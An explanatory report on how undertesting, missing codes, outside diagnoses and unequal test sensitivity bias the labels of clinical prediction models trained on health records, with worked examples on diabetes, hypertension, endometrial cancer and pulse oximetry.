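# Predicting the diagnosis a patient would receive under timely and accurate testing

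## How a disease becomes a recorded diagnosis

Clinical prediction models estimate the chance that a patient has a disease, or will develop it within some period. Doctors and health services use these estimates to decide whom to screen and whom to treat early. Developers often build the models from electronic health records, which usually cover far more patients than a purpose-built study. But these records contain diagnoses, and a patient's disease becomes a recorded diagnosis only if someone offers a test, the patient accepts it, the test detects the disease, and somebody records the result in time. These steps can fail more often for some groups of patients than for others, and a model trained on the records will then underestimate risk most in the groups where the health service misses the most disease. One proposed remedy is to have the model predict the diagnosis a patient would have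 received if testing had been timely and accurate, called the idealised diagnosis target in this report.

Most of these models are trained by supervised learning. The developer supplies data on many past patients, including features such as age, blood pressure and earlier illnesses, and a label that is 1 if the patient has a recorded diagnosis and 0 otherwise. The training program adjusts the model until the risks it calculates from the features are as close as possible to the labels. A label of 0 lowers the predicted risk for similar patients, whether the patient tested negative or was never tested. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, therefore distinguish the target, which is the outcome a system claims to predict, from the label, which also depends on testing, coding and documentation.

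Past diagnoses used as input features can also be missing from the record. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) gives the example of a program that ranks emergency patients for beds partly by their past diagnoses. If a patient's heart failure is on file only at another hospital, the program treats that patient like one who never had heart failure and assigns a lower risk.

### One patient's path

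Type 2 diabetes, in which the body makes too little insulin or responds poorly to it, can go unnoticed for a long time. Doctors can detect it with the HbA1c blood test, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months; 48 millimoles per mole or more is in the diabetic range. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Seidu (2026), a general practitioner in Leicester, describes a woman with heart failure who came for a routine review feeling reasonably well. Her notes showed no recent check for diabetes, so Seidu added an HbA1c test to her other blood tests. The result was in the diabetic range, though she had had no idea her blood sugar was high.

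She was diagnosed because she kept the appointment, the doctor noticed the gap in her notes, she gave blood, and the test detected the disease. For a model to learn from her case, the practice also has to enter the diagnosis as a code, a standard entry that software can search and count. If any of these steps had failed, her record would have looked like that of a woman without diabetes. Seidu adds that around 3 in 10 participants in four large heart failure trials had undiagnosed diabetes.

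### Notation, and why untested patients count as healthy

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, put this path into five variables:

- Y is the disease: 1 if the patient has it, 0 if not. The developer never observes Y directly.
- T is testing: 1 if the patient had the test, 0 if not.
- X stands for the patient's features.
- A is the patient's group, for instance sex, race or the hospital attended.
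- Ỹ ("Y tilde") is the recorded label. It equals Y when T = 1, and developers set it to 0 when T = 0.

The label is Ỹ = T × Y, so it can be wrong only by marking an ill patient as healthy. This assumes a perfect test, but Chang and colleagues note that the scheme also works for imperfect tests if T = 1 is redefined as "tested, and with a correct result".

They also assume that the decision to test depends on X and A. It follows that a model with enough data, and with both X and A as inputs, will learn

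P(Ỹ = 1 | X, A) = P(Y = 1 | X, A) × P(T = 1 | X, A),

which is the true risk multiplied by the testing probability. Two patients at equal risk receive different predictions if doctors test people like the first more often than people like the second (the undertesting of the paper's title).

Developers often take outcomes from test results, which marks untested patients as healthy. They do this partly because having clinicians read the notes of every patient in a large database is prohibitively expensive. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, many models use definitions that depend on laboratory tests, so untested patients are automatically counted as negative.

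Training only on tested patients can discard most of the data. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied chronic kidney disease in 123,460 people in the UK. They estimated that about 2.5% of those with no kidney disease or only its early stage had the relevant urine test in any six months. If that rate held steady, more than three quarters of them would go five years without a test. Tested patients also tend to be those a doctor already thought were at risk, so a model fitted to them may not work for the untested patients on whom a hospital or practice would want to use it.

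### The product rule

For an ill patient, the steps combine by multiplication, since each applies only to the people left over from the one before:

share of ill patients with a recorded diagnosis = share offered a test × share accepting × sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test marks positive. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it marks negative. In an invented example, Group A (A = 0) and Group B (A = 1) each have 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are ill, and there are no false positives.

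| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offered a test | 800 (80%) | 500 (50%) |
| Accept it | 720 (90% of those offered) | 350 (70% of those offered) |
| Test positive and enter the record | 648 (90% of those tested) | 280 (80% of those tested) |
| Risk a model learns from the records | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| True risk | 10% | 10% |

The disease is equally common in both groups, yet the model predicts more than twice the risk for Group A as for Group B. None of the three differences looks unusually large for a real health service, and the difference in sensitivity is small, but their effects multiply. If doctors offered tests to Group B as often as to Group A, the recorded cases in Group B would rise from 280 to 448, still well short of the 648 in Group A.

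Most of the labels are correct, which helps explain why the problem is easy to overlook. Of the 9,720 people in Group B with a label of 0, 9,000 are healthy. Hiding group membership from the model does not correct the labels. If nothing else distinguished the groups, the model would assign everyone a risk of 4.6%, less than half the true risk.

Assuming no false positives is a simplification. NHS England has reported that in 2024/25 some laboratories using one model of analyser produced HbA1c readings that were too high, and that people were reportedly misdiagnosed with type 2 diabetes as a result.

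### Measuring a model's errors

The AUC (area under the curve), one of three measures that recur in this field, is the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. If two ill patients have predicted risks of 30% and 10%, and two healthy patients have risks of 20% and 5%, the ill patient has the higher risk in three of the four possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC below 0.5 means the model tends to rank healthy patients above ill ones.

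Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the disease occurs. Of 200 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 should have the disease. If 30 do, the model underestimates risk for patients like these, even if it ranks patients well by risk.

The observed-to-expected ratio summarizes calibration by dividing the number of cases that occur by the number the model predicts. In Group A, 1,000 cases occur and the model predicts 648, a ratio of 1.54. In Group B the ratio is 3.57. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated patients whose true disease they knew, and trained a model on the diagnoses without correction. The model's ratio in the underdiagnosed group was 1.34, counting as observed the cases doctors would have diagnosed if they had tested this group as often as the better-monitored one.

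Calculating any of the three measures requires knowing who is ill, and a developer who has only the records will use Ỹ in place of Y. With Ỹ, the model in the example has a ratio of exactly 1 in both groups. Its AUC is also misleading. If group is the only feature, the model's true AUC is 0.5, because illness is equally common in both groups and group therefore can't help rank ill people above healthy ones. Against the recorded labels, the AUC is about 0.60. The model appears to have some skill at finding disease, but it has only learned which group's disease is more often recorded.

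### How much disease goes unrecorded

Barr, Head and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling the hidden burden* that healthcare data cannot reveal underdiagnosis. Population surveys can reveal it if they test everyone who agrees and ask whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with the disease. The Health Survey for England does this for diabetes and hypertension (persistently high blood pressure), and most English estimates of underdiagnosis come from it.

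Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues cite estimates that around 30% of cases are undiagnosed for both type 2 diabetes and hypertension. The diabetes figure comes from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which pooled blood samples from 26,751 adults surveyed between 2013 and 2019. ONS's *Risk factors for pre-diabetes and undiagnosed type 2 diabetes in England* (2024) estimated that 7% of adults had the disease and that 30% of those, about 1 million people, were undiagnosed.

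Newer figures for diabetes are somewhat lower. NHS England's *Adults' health* reports that 9% of adults in the 2024 survey had diabetes of any type, 7% diagnosed and 2% undiagnosed. Allowing for rounding, between 17% and 28% of cases were undiagnosed. Barr and colleagues, also counting all types, estimated that 22% of cases were undiagnosed in 2019, down from 26% in 2011. A single year's survey can give a very different result. For 2022, NatCen (2024), the research centre that runs the survey, reported that 6% of adults had diagnosed diabetes and 5% had undiagnosed diabetes, which would make nearly half of all cases undiagnosed. The pooled estimates are probably more reliable.

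In the 2024 survey, 32% of adults had hypertension and 9% had it undiagnosed, which means about 28% of cases were undiagnosed. Barr and colleagues estimated 23% for 2011 to 2019, with no change over time, but they counted only high systolic (upper) readings, whereas NHS England counts a high systolic or diastolic (lower) reading.

Differences between groups matter more for a prediction model than the averages, and some are wide. ONS found that 50% of people aged 16 to 44 with type 2 diabetes were undiagnosed, against 27% of those aged 75 and over. If the labels missed the same shares of true cases, a model that fitted the labels perfectly would have an observed-to-expected ratio for true cases of 2.0 in the younger group and about 1.4 in the older. For hypertension, BBC News' *Hidden high blood pressure in young people revealed* reports ONS figures of 66% undiagnosed among affected men aged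 16 to 24 and 17% among those aged 75 and over.

A developer cannot assume that the same groups are underdiagnosed for every disease, because some expected gaps are absent or reversed. Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes is more common among adults in Black and Asian ethnic groups than in the rest of the adult population (5% against 2%), but ONS found that this is because the disease itself is more common in those groups. Among people who have it, the proportion undiagnosed is similar. Barr and colleagues found that people with hypertension were less likely to be undiagnosed in deprived areas than in affluent ones, while people with depression were more likely to be undiagnosed in deprived areas.

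The surveys are also imperfect, because they rely on people remembering a diagnosis and measure blood pressure on a single occasion, when some people's readings are higher or lower than usual. In *Measurement error adjusted prevalence of undiagnosed hypertension in England*, Castanon, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used a validated formula to predict what readings would be outside the clinic. Among people aged 40 and over with no diagnosis, this lowered the estimated share with hypertension from 27.7% to 21.8%, or about 4.2 million people in England. The estimate hardly changed for men (30.9% to 29.8%) but fell from 24.9% to 14.6% for women, so the share for men went from modestly higher than the share for women to about twice as high.

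### From test result to code

A disease can also go unrecorded after a test has found it, because nobody enters a code. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared codes with laboratory results for seven conditions that a blood test can define, including anaemia, low sodium and acute kidney injury. It used 59,298 admissions to a children's hospital in Toronto, 24,639 children's admissions at Stanford in California, and a set of adult admissions at Stanford. When the laboratory result was taken as the truth, the codes had an average sensitivity of 0.20, meaning that about four in five admissions with a condition had no code for it. Average specificity was 0.98, so admissions without a condition seldom carried its code.

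Two hospitals can differ widely in how often they code high potassium. By each laboratory's own limits, 9.2% of Toronto admissions and 6.5% of Stanford admissions had it, but only 0.1% and 1.4% had a code for it. The hospitals set different limits for a normal result, and under a common definition the laboratory figures were 5.7% and 7.5%. The different limits do little to explain the coding rates. Doctors may have seen no reason to code mild cases, but Toronto had 810 admissions with severely high potassium and only 38 with a code.

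When a model's labels come from diagnosis codes, the product rule needs a fourth factor, the share of positive results that someone codes. Labels taken directly from laboratory results don't miss uncoded positives, but they still depend on who had a blood test. The Toronto hospital ran significantly fewer of all seven tests per day of stay than Stanford did.

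## Referral: who gets tested

Doctors mostly order tests for patients they suspect of having a disease, and they suspect disease more often in some groups than in others. Chang and colleagues cite lower rates of colon cancer screening among Black patients and biased heart assessments of women. But a lower testing rate can be reasonable when a group has less of the disease. Chang and colleagues therefore define one term for unequal testing and another for unequal testing among patients with the same risk of disease.

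### Unequal testing and undertesting

Disparate censorship occurs when two groups of patients have different overall testing rates. In symbols, P₀(t) ≠ P₁(t), where P₀(t) and P₁(t) are the probabilities that patients in group 0 and group 1 have the test. Statisticians call a value censored when it exists but nobody observed it, as with the true disease status of an untested patient.

Undertesting concerns patients at the same risk. Let r be the probability of disease given a patient's features, and Pₐ(t | r) the probability that a patient in group a with risk r has the test. Doctors undertest group 1 relative to group 0 if

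∫ max(0, P₀(t | r) − P₁(t | r)) dr > 0.

The integral adds up the gaps that disadvantage group 1 across all levels of risk. Gaps in the other direction count as zero, so extra tests for low-risk patients in group 1 don't offset missing tests among its high-risk patients. Doctors can therefore undertest each group relative to the other, at different levels of risk.

In an invented example, three clinics have 1,000 patients each, and every patient has a risk of either 20% or 2%.

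| | North | South | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at 20% risk | 200 | 600 | 400 |
| Patients at 2% risk | 800 | 400 | 600 |
| Share tested at 20% risk | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Share tested at 2% risk | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Total tested | 260 | 580 | 260 |

South tests more than twice as many patients as North, a difference called disparate censorship. But patients at the same risk have the same chance of being tested at either clinic, so North does not undertest. East has the same overall testing rate as North but does undertest. About 40 of its 80 ill patients in the 20% risk category go untested, compared with 4 of 40 at North. Overall testing rates are therefore not enough to identify which clinic undertests.

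Undertesting doesn't always produce wrong labels. If all the patients doctors decline to test are healthy, labeling them 0 is correct. Chang and colleagues focus on the case where doctors leave a larger share of ill patients untested in one group than in the other.

### When undertesting distorts a ranking

Many clinics use a model to rank patients and then treat as many from the top as their resources allow. Chang and colleagues ask when biased labels make the ranking worse for one group. They calculate the AUC within each group and a cross-group AUC, which is the chance that a random ill patient from one group ranks above a random healthy patient from the other. If this chance is much lower for one group's ill patients than for the other's, they are losing treatment places to healthy patients from the other group.

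Chang and colleagues consider three settings. In the simplest, the groups have the same distribution of features, and the features relate to disease in the same way in each group. No gap in ranking arises, however unevenly doctors test, because a patient's group cannot be inferred from the features. The predictions can still be far too low, but for both groups alike. The researchers think this setting is unlikely in practice, because other features often differ between the groups even when a developer leaves out race or sex.

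Suppose next that the groups have different features, but two patients with the same features have the same risk. For example, one group might have more people with high blood pressure. Doctors test everyone whose risk score is above a threshold, which may differ between groups, plus a small random share of the rest. Chang and colleagues prove that the gap in ranking shrinks to zero as the data grow if doctors miss no ill patients, or if the threshold for the high-risk group is no higher than the threshold for the low-risk group.

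This happens because doctors routinely test only one of the groups when patients' scores fall between the two thresholds. As the score rises, the high-risk group makes up a growing share of these patients. If doctors test the high-risk group, the share of patients with a recorded diagnosis also rises with the score, and the model learns to rank patients correctly. If doctors test the low-risk group instead, recorded diagnoses can become rarer as the score rises, and the model can learn to rank sicker patients lower. The proof assumes that the features perfectly separate ill from healthy patients and that risk scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

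In the remaining setting, the groups have the same distribution of features, but the features relate differently to disease. Chang and colleagues give the example of heart attacks, whose symptoms may differ between women and men. They prove that in this setting the gap shrinks to zero if the model knows each patient's group and the boundaries are parallel within each group. With two features, the boundaries are lines on a graph, one separating ill patients from healthy ones and the other separating tested patients from untested ones. The lines are parallel when doctors give each feature the same relative weight as it has in the disease. Doctors may still require too much evidence before testing, but the ill patients they miss are then the ones at lowest risk, so the order of patients by risk is preserved.

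The lines cross when doctors look for the wrong signs. If they mainly test patients with chest pain in a group whose heart attacks mainly cause breathlessness, they will miss some of the patients at highest risk, and the model will learn to give breathlessness little weight. The authors call the parallel condition restrictive, and nobody can check it from the records alone, because the line between ill and healthy patients is wrong in those records.

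### The simulation

Chang and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size, with 10 features per patient, to see how large the gaps might be. A patient was ill if their features added up to a score above 5 out of 10. Doctors tested everyone who scored above a threshold, which the researchers varied from 5 to 7, and 5% of those below it. At a threshold of 5, doctors missed no ill patients. The researchers trained each model on 2,000 patients, evaluated it against the true disease status of 20,000 others, and repeated this 100 times.

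| | Wrong labels | AUC, low-risk group | AUC, high-risk group | Gap in cross-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 5 for both groups | None | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.039 |
| Threshold of 7 for the high-risk group only | 68% of the high-risk group | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.166 |
| Threshold of 7 for the low-risk group only | 26% of the low-risk group | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.057 |

Undertesting the high-risk group did far more damage than undertesting the low-risk group, as the theory suggests. When the high-risk group was undertested, the low-risk group had the lower AUC, even though doctors had missed none of its ill patients. The two groups share a model, so missing labels in one group can worsen predictions in the other.

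The comparison exaggerates how much it matters which group doctors undertest. The high-risk group contains most of the ill patients, so a high threshold there produces many more wrong labels. At lower thresholds for that group, the gap in cross-group AUC was 0.045 when 14.5% of its labels were wrong and 0.075 when 37.7% were wrong. The low-risk group's gap of 0.057, with 26% of labels wrong, falls between these. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from how many ill patients doctors miss.

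To test the setting where features relate differently to disease in the two groups, the authors rotated the boundary between ill and healthy patients in one group. With four features rotated and a threshold of 7 in that group, the gap in AUC between the groups was 0.215 at 90 degrees and 0.266 at 180 degrees. With no rotation the boundaries are parallel and the gap should in theory vanish, but it was still 0.143. The theorem assumes unlimited data. The training set of 2,000 patients, with few recorded cases left in the undertested group, was evidently too small for the theorem to help much, and many clinical datasets are no larger.

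### Testing rates in a Boston hospital

Real medical records show that some groups are tested more than others, though not necessarily that any group is tested too little. Many medical models are trained on MIMIC-IV, a research database of admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Chang and colleagues used it to compare 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients, counting how many in each group included each of nine common tests.

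| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| Basic metabolic panel (blood salts, sugar and kidney function) | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Chest X-ray | 27.6% | 26.6% |
| Blood culture | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| Arterial blood gas | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Troponin T (heart damage) | 8.7% | 8.6% |

Black patients received seven of the nine tests at significantly lower rates, all except troponin and the D-dimer test for blood clots. The gap in blood cultures matters for sepsis models in particular, because some definitions of sepsis require a doctor to have ordered a blood culture.

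Chang and colleagues acknowledge that these figures do not prove undertesting. They did not adjust for age, reason for admission or severity of illness, any of which could explain part of the gap. With more than 400,000 admissions, small differences easily reach statistical significance, and even the one-percentage-point gap in chest X-rays did so in a subset of about 149,000. The consistent direction is still a reason for concern, but the figures come from one hospital, and *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* lists test-ordering patterns among the reasons even simple laboratory data differ between hospitals.

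Showing that a group is undertested requires a measure of risk that does not depend on who was tested. Chang and colleagues suggest threshold tests, a statistical method for estimating how much risk doctors require before they test patients in each group. They regard detecting undertesting as an open problem when features relate differently to disease in the two groups. Chang and Wiens have since developed an algorithm that estimates the results untested patients would have had.

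### Diagnoses made elsewhere

A hospital's records can also lack a diagnosis because the patient went to another hospital. *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models* (Yan, 2025) defines observability as the share of true outcomes that a record captures, or P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 1) in the notation above. Missed tests also lower observability. Unlike a missed test, however, a diagnosis made elsewhere often appears in another dataset, which makes it possible to estimate how many such diagnoses are missing.

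Yan did this for readmissions within 30 days of going home among patients with kidney failure. Duke University's health system in North Carolina records a readmission only if the patient returns to Duke. Medicare, the US public insurer that covers most people with kidney failure, has records of readmissions to other hospitals too because it pays for them. Yan gave more weight to Medicare patients in North Carolina who resembled Duke's patients on 270 characteristics, such as age, length of stay and diagnoses. From the weighted data, Yan estimated a true readmission rate of 27.4%. The rate in Duke's records was 25.1%, so they captured about 92% of readmissions.

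The estimated share of readmissions captured in Duke's records varied widely between groups. It was 98% for men and 84% for women, and 93% for Black patients, 80% for White patients and 57% for Hispanic patients. The Hispanic estimate is based on only 93 hospital stays, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 84%. A model trained on these records would underestimate readmission risk more for White patients than for Black patients. The estimates depend on the weighted Medicare patients being comparable to Duke's. The two datasets also cover different years, 2014 to 2018 for Medicare and 2015 to 2022 for Duke.

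Yan also asks whether a model should use a patient's group. The answer depends on whether the group characteristic affects the true risk, the recording, or both, which can't be determined from the records. In simulations, a characteristic that affected only the true risk belonged in the model, because leaving it out made the errors differ between groups. A characteristic that affected only the recording was better left out, because the model then underestimated risk by the same amount in both groups. For a characteristic that raised the risk, leaving it out usually gave the smaller difference in errors if it made recording less likely, and including it usually did if it made recording more likely.

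Because recorded outcomes can hide a model's errors, developers can't rely on them to decide whether to include the group characteristic either. In one simulation, the groups had equal risk, but the records included nearly all cases in one group and about 27% in the other. Measured against the recorded outcomes, the difference in calibration between the groups was 0.366 without the group characteristic and 0.002 with it. A developer would conclude that including the characteristic had fixed the model, but it had made the model underestimate risk, and only in the poorly recorded group. The difference in AUC between the groups was 0.152 either way, so it would not have revealed the problem. The developer has to know from some other source why a group has fewer recorded cases.

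### From low predictions to fewer tests

These errors could grow once doctors act on the predictions. Duke, for example, already uses a readmission model to choose patients for case management, medication checks and follow-up. Chang and colleagues describe how testing could create a feedback loop. Doctors undertest a group, so a model trained on the records predicts little disease in that group. Doctors order fewer tests in response, and the next set of records contains even fewer cases.

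How doctors use the predictions determines whether the loop preserves a gap or widens it. Suppose two groups of equal size both have a true risk of 10%, the test is perfect, and doctors test 80% of Group A and 50% of Group B. The model learns risks of 8% and 5%. If the health service now shares out the same number of tests in proportion to predicted risk, it will again test 80% and 50%, and a retrained model will learn the same risks, so the gap will stay the same. If the service instead tests everyone with a predicted risk above 6%, it will test all of Group A and nobody in Group B. A retrained model will then learn risks of 10% and zero, and because nobody in Group B is being tested, later records will contain no diagnoses that could correct the estimate of zero.

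Continuing to test some patients regardless of their predicted risk would prevent that extreme outcome. The theorems of Chang and colleagues also include a share of patients tested at random, because without them the model may have nothing to learn from.

Chang and colleagues propose the loop but do not simulate it or observe it in a deployed system. They train each model in their simulation once, on testing decisions that no model has influenced, and they only count tests when they compare hospital admissions. The mechanism is plausible, but they do not estimate how often it happens or how strong it is. To observe it, researchers would need testing rates for each group before and after a hospital introduced a model, and a way to compare patients at equal risk.

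### What a referral reveals

The decision to test is a source of information as well as error. A doctor can see that a patient looks pale or hear about a sick relative, and may order a test without recording either. Two patients with identical records may then differ in risk, and the one the doctor tests is more likely to be ill.

This breaks the assumption, made by Chang and colleagues, that testing depends only on a patient's group and recorded features. The general formula is

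P(Ỹ = 1 | X, A) = P(Y = 1 | X, A, T = 1) × P(T = 1 | X, A),

where the first factor on the right is the risk among tested patients, which may be well above the risk among everyone with the same record. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, 10 of them are ill, and doctors test 20. If doctors choose at random, they will find about 2 cases. If they notice signs that the record lacks, they might find 8, so the labels are much more accurate than the low testing rate suggests. Someone who corrected the labels by dividing the recorded rate by the testing probability would get the right answer in the first case (2% ÷ 0.2 = 10%) and a fourfold overestimate in the second (8% ÷ 0.2 = 40%).

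Unrecorded signs also complicate any claim of undertesting. If doctors test fewer women than men with the same recorded features, they may be overlooking disease in women, or they may be responding to differences they saw but did not record. Mullainathan and Obermeyer address this problem in their work on testing for heart attacks.

*Phenotypic signatures in clinical data enable systematic identification of patients* (Morley, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, trained to predict which patients doctors send for a chromosomal microarray, a test that finds missing or duplicated stretches of DNA. The researchers deliberately used the doctor's decision to test as the label, whatever the result, partly because confirmed diagnoses were scarce and spread over many rare diseases. Theodore Morley, quoted by the medical center, said they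 wanted a model that "captures and automates clinical suspicion of a genetic disease".

The data came from 2,286 patients who had the test and 9,144 similar patients who had not. The model's only inputs were diagnosis codes. In patients held back from training, it had an AUC of 0.97 and correctly classified 87% of those who had the test and 96% of those who had not. In the journal version of the paper, Morley, Han, Castro and colleagues (2021) also reported an AUC of 0.95 in a hospital system outside Vanderbilt.

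To check whether the model could find disease as well as predict referrals, the researchers used 6,445 patients whose DNA they could examine through Vanderbilt's biobank. Of these patients, 46 carried a missing or duplicated stretch of DNA known to cause disease. The model gave these carriers a median probability of 0.97, so half of them scored at least that high. This is good evidence that doctors' suspicion tracks real genetic disease, though 46 carriers is a small number and the median gives little information about the lowest scores. According to Medical Xpress' *Predictive model identifies patients for genetic testing* (2021), the researchers also estimated that more than 2,000 Vanderbilt patients had an unrecognised variant of this type that a genetic test could find.

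The result is better evidence for using referral as a label than for the idea that doctors see what the record lacks. The model uses only the codes, so it can reproduce a doctor's suspicion only as far as the codes capture the reasons for it. It can help patients who have not yet been referred but whose codes resemble those of people doctors usually refer. It is much less useful for groups whose symptoms doctors seldom recognise or write down. Douglas Ruderfer, who led the study, has said that genetic testing does not equally reach everyone who might benefit. A model trained on referrals may reproduce some of that inequality.

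Referral habits also change. *Characterizing trends in clinical genetic testing* (Bastarache, Tinker and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.8 million Vanderbilt patients over two decades and found that the number receiving genetic tests increased. A model trained on past referrals may therefore select fewer patients for testing than doctors would today. Ruderfer and Morley have since begun training a model on confirmed diagnoses, which have become more plentiful as testing has grown. These diagnoses indicate disease more directly than referrals do, but they exist only for patients whom a doctor chose to test.

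## Tests that detect disease better in some groups than in others

Testing every patient would stop referral habits from affecting the labels, but the labels could still be biased because some tests miss more disease in one group than in another. The product rule accounts for these missed cases through sensitivity, but it leaves out false positives, which can hide the bias.

### Correcting the positive rate

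Let p be the true prevalence, meaning the share of a group that is ill, and suppose everyone has the test. Positive results come from ill people whom the test detects and from healthy people whom it wrongly marks as ill:

positive rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (positive rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. It requires a test that does better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

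In an invented example, two groups have the same prevalence and the same specificity, but the test is less sensitive in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 10% | 10% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Share of the group who are ill and test positive | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Share of the group who are healthy and test positive | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Positive rate | 13.5% | 10.5% |
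| Corrected with each group's own sensitivity | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected with 90% for both groups | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| Corrected with 75% for both groups | 12.1% | 7.9% |

Group B's positive rate is close to its true prevalence only because the test happens to produce about as many false positives as missed cases. It misses 40% of the ill people in Group B, and about 43% of the people with a positive result are healthy.

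The correction recovers the true 10% in both groups if the developer knows each group's sensitivity. Researchers often measure sensitivity mainly in one group, and a developer who applies Group A's figure to Group B will underestimate disease there by about a third. Misjudging specificity can cause larger errors. If the developer believes it is 90% when it is 95%, the estimates fall to 4.4% for Group A and 1.0% for Group B, because most people are healthy and a small change in the false positive rate affects many of them.

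Even a perfect correction gives only the number of ill people in a group, not which labels are wrong. A developer can still use the formula to correct a model's prediction for each patient, by replacing the group's positive rate with the patient's predicted chance of testing positive. This works if the test is equally sensitive for all ill patients in the group, but it often isn't, because advanced disease tends to be easier to detect. Without correction, the model can rank patients from different groups in the wrong order. A Group A patient with a true risk of 15% has a 17.8% chance of a positive result, while a Group B patient with a true risk of 20% has only a 16% chance.

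### Ultrasound and endometrial cancer

Endometrial cancer starts in the lining of the womb, and its usual first symptom is bleeding after the menopause. For years, US guidelines let doctors begin with an ultrasound through the vagina to measure the lining's thickness. If the lining was thin, usually 4 mm or less, the patient needed no biopsy, so any cancer would go unrecorded at least until the bleeding returned.

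In *Endometrial Thickness as Diagnostic Triage for Endometrial Cancer Among Black Individuals*, Doll, Pike and colleagues (2024) studied 1,494 Black patients in a ten-hospital system who had the lining of their womb measured by ultrasound and later had their womb removed. The reference test was a pathologist's examination of the womb. This is much better than the usual reference test because every patient had it, whatever the ultrasound result, so the researchers could count cancers in patients with thin linings. They found 210 cancers.

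| Cut-off | Cancers with a lining thinner than the cut-off | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Earlier pooled estimate of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 8 | 96.2% (92.6–98.3%) | 98% |
| 4 mm | 20 | 90.5% (85.7–94.1%) | 95% |
| 5 mm | 24 | 88.6% (83.5–92.5%) | 90% |

The earlier estimates in the table come from Timmermans and colleagues, as reported in an older article in Contemporary OB/GYN. Doll and colleagues had no White comparison group, so the case for lower sensitivity in Black patients depends partly on which earlier estimates one compares their results with. Only their 4 mm result is clearly lower than the estimates in the table. The gap is larger when the comparison is with the meta-analysis that guidelines almost always cite, which found a sensitivity of 96% at 5 mm, according to *Diagnostic Strategies for Postmenopausal Bleeding*.

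Sensitivity also varies with the setting. *Screening Strategies to Improve Early Diagnosis in Endometrial Cancer* cites a UK screening trial of 48,230 women in which a cut-off of 5.15 mm had a sensitivity of 80.5%, lower than any sensitivity Doll and colleagues found. A developer who uses a published sensitivity in the Rogan-Gladen correction could easily have a value that is wrong by ten percentage points.

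There is more direct evidence that the scan fails more often in some groups than in others. Nolin (2025), in *Performance of ultrasound and rates of guideline-concordant care*, examined records of 3,614 patients with bleeding after menopause. The scan did not show the whole lining in 18.8% of Black patients and 5.9% of White patients. The main reason was fibroids, benign growths that can block the view; 71.5% of Black patients and 43.3% of White patients had them. Only 53.5% of all patients with an inadequate scan had a biopsy afterward. If that share was the same in both groups, about 9% of Black patients and 3% of White patients had neither a clear scan nor a biopsy. Doll and colleagues excluded 266 patients whose lining was not visible, so their sensitivities do not account for this kind of failure.

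According to *Racioethnic Disparities in Endometrial Cancer Outcomes*, ultrasound can also be unreliable for some aggressive, high-risk tumour types that disproportionately affect Black women. Serous cancer is one of these types, and Cleveland Clinic's *New Guidance Supports Dual Assessment Methods for Postmenopausal Bleeding* quotes an estimate that relying on a thin uterine lining to rule out cancer may miss about a quarter of serous cancers in Black women.

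In April 2026 the American College of Obstetricians & Gynecologists (ACOG) began recommending both ultrasound and biopsy for most patients with bleeding after menopause. In *David Shalowitz, MD, MSHP, explains new dual approach for postmenopausal bleeding* (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026), Shalowitz, who wrote the guidance, said that a 4 mm cut-off may miss 5% to 12% of cancers and that only 2 of the 40 studies in a recent meta-analysis took place in the United States. Doctors may still omit the biopsy after a single episode of bleeding if the whole lining is visible and thin, the patient has no major risk factors and follow-up care is easy to reach. Shalowitz counts Black race among the risk factors.

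The change also complicates training a model on US records, because diagnoses from before and after April 2026 will increasingly come from different tests. If recorded cancers rise faster among Black women in the next few years, better detection may explain part of the rise.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Testing a blood sample from an artery is more accurate but more invasive. A 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, led by Michael Sjoding, compared the two methods in hospital patients. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, the arterial sample showed an oxygen saturation below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% of cases for White patients.

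These figures are shares of patients with reassuring readings, so they depend on how common low oxygen is in each group as well as on the device. A developer cannot use them as sensitivities in the Rogan-Gladen formula. But they do show the danger of using oximeter readings as labels, because a model trained on those labels to predict low oxygen would learn that many Black patients with low oxygen were well.

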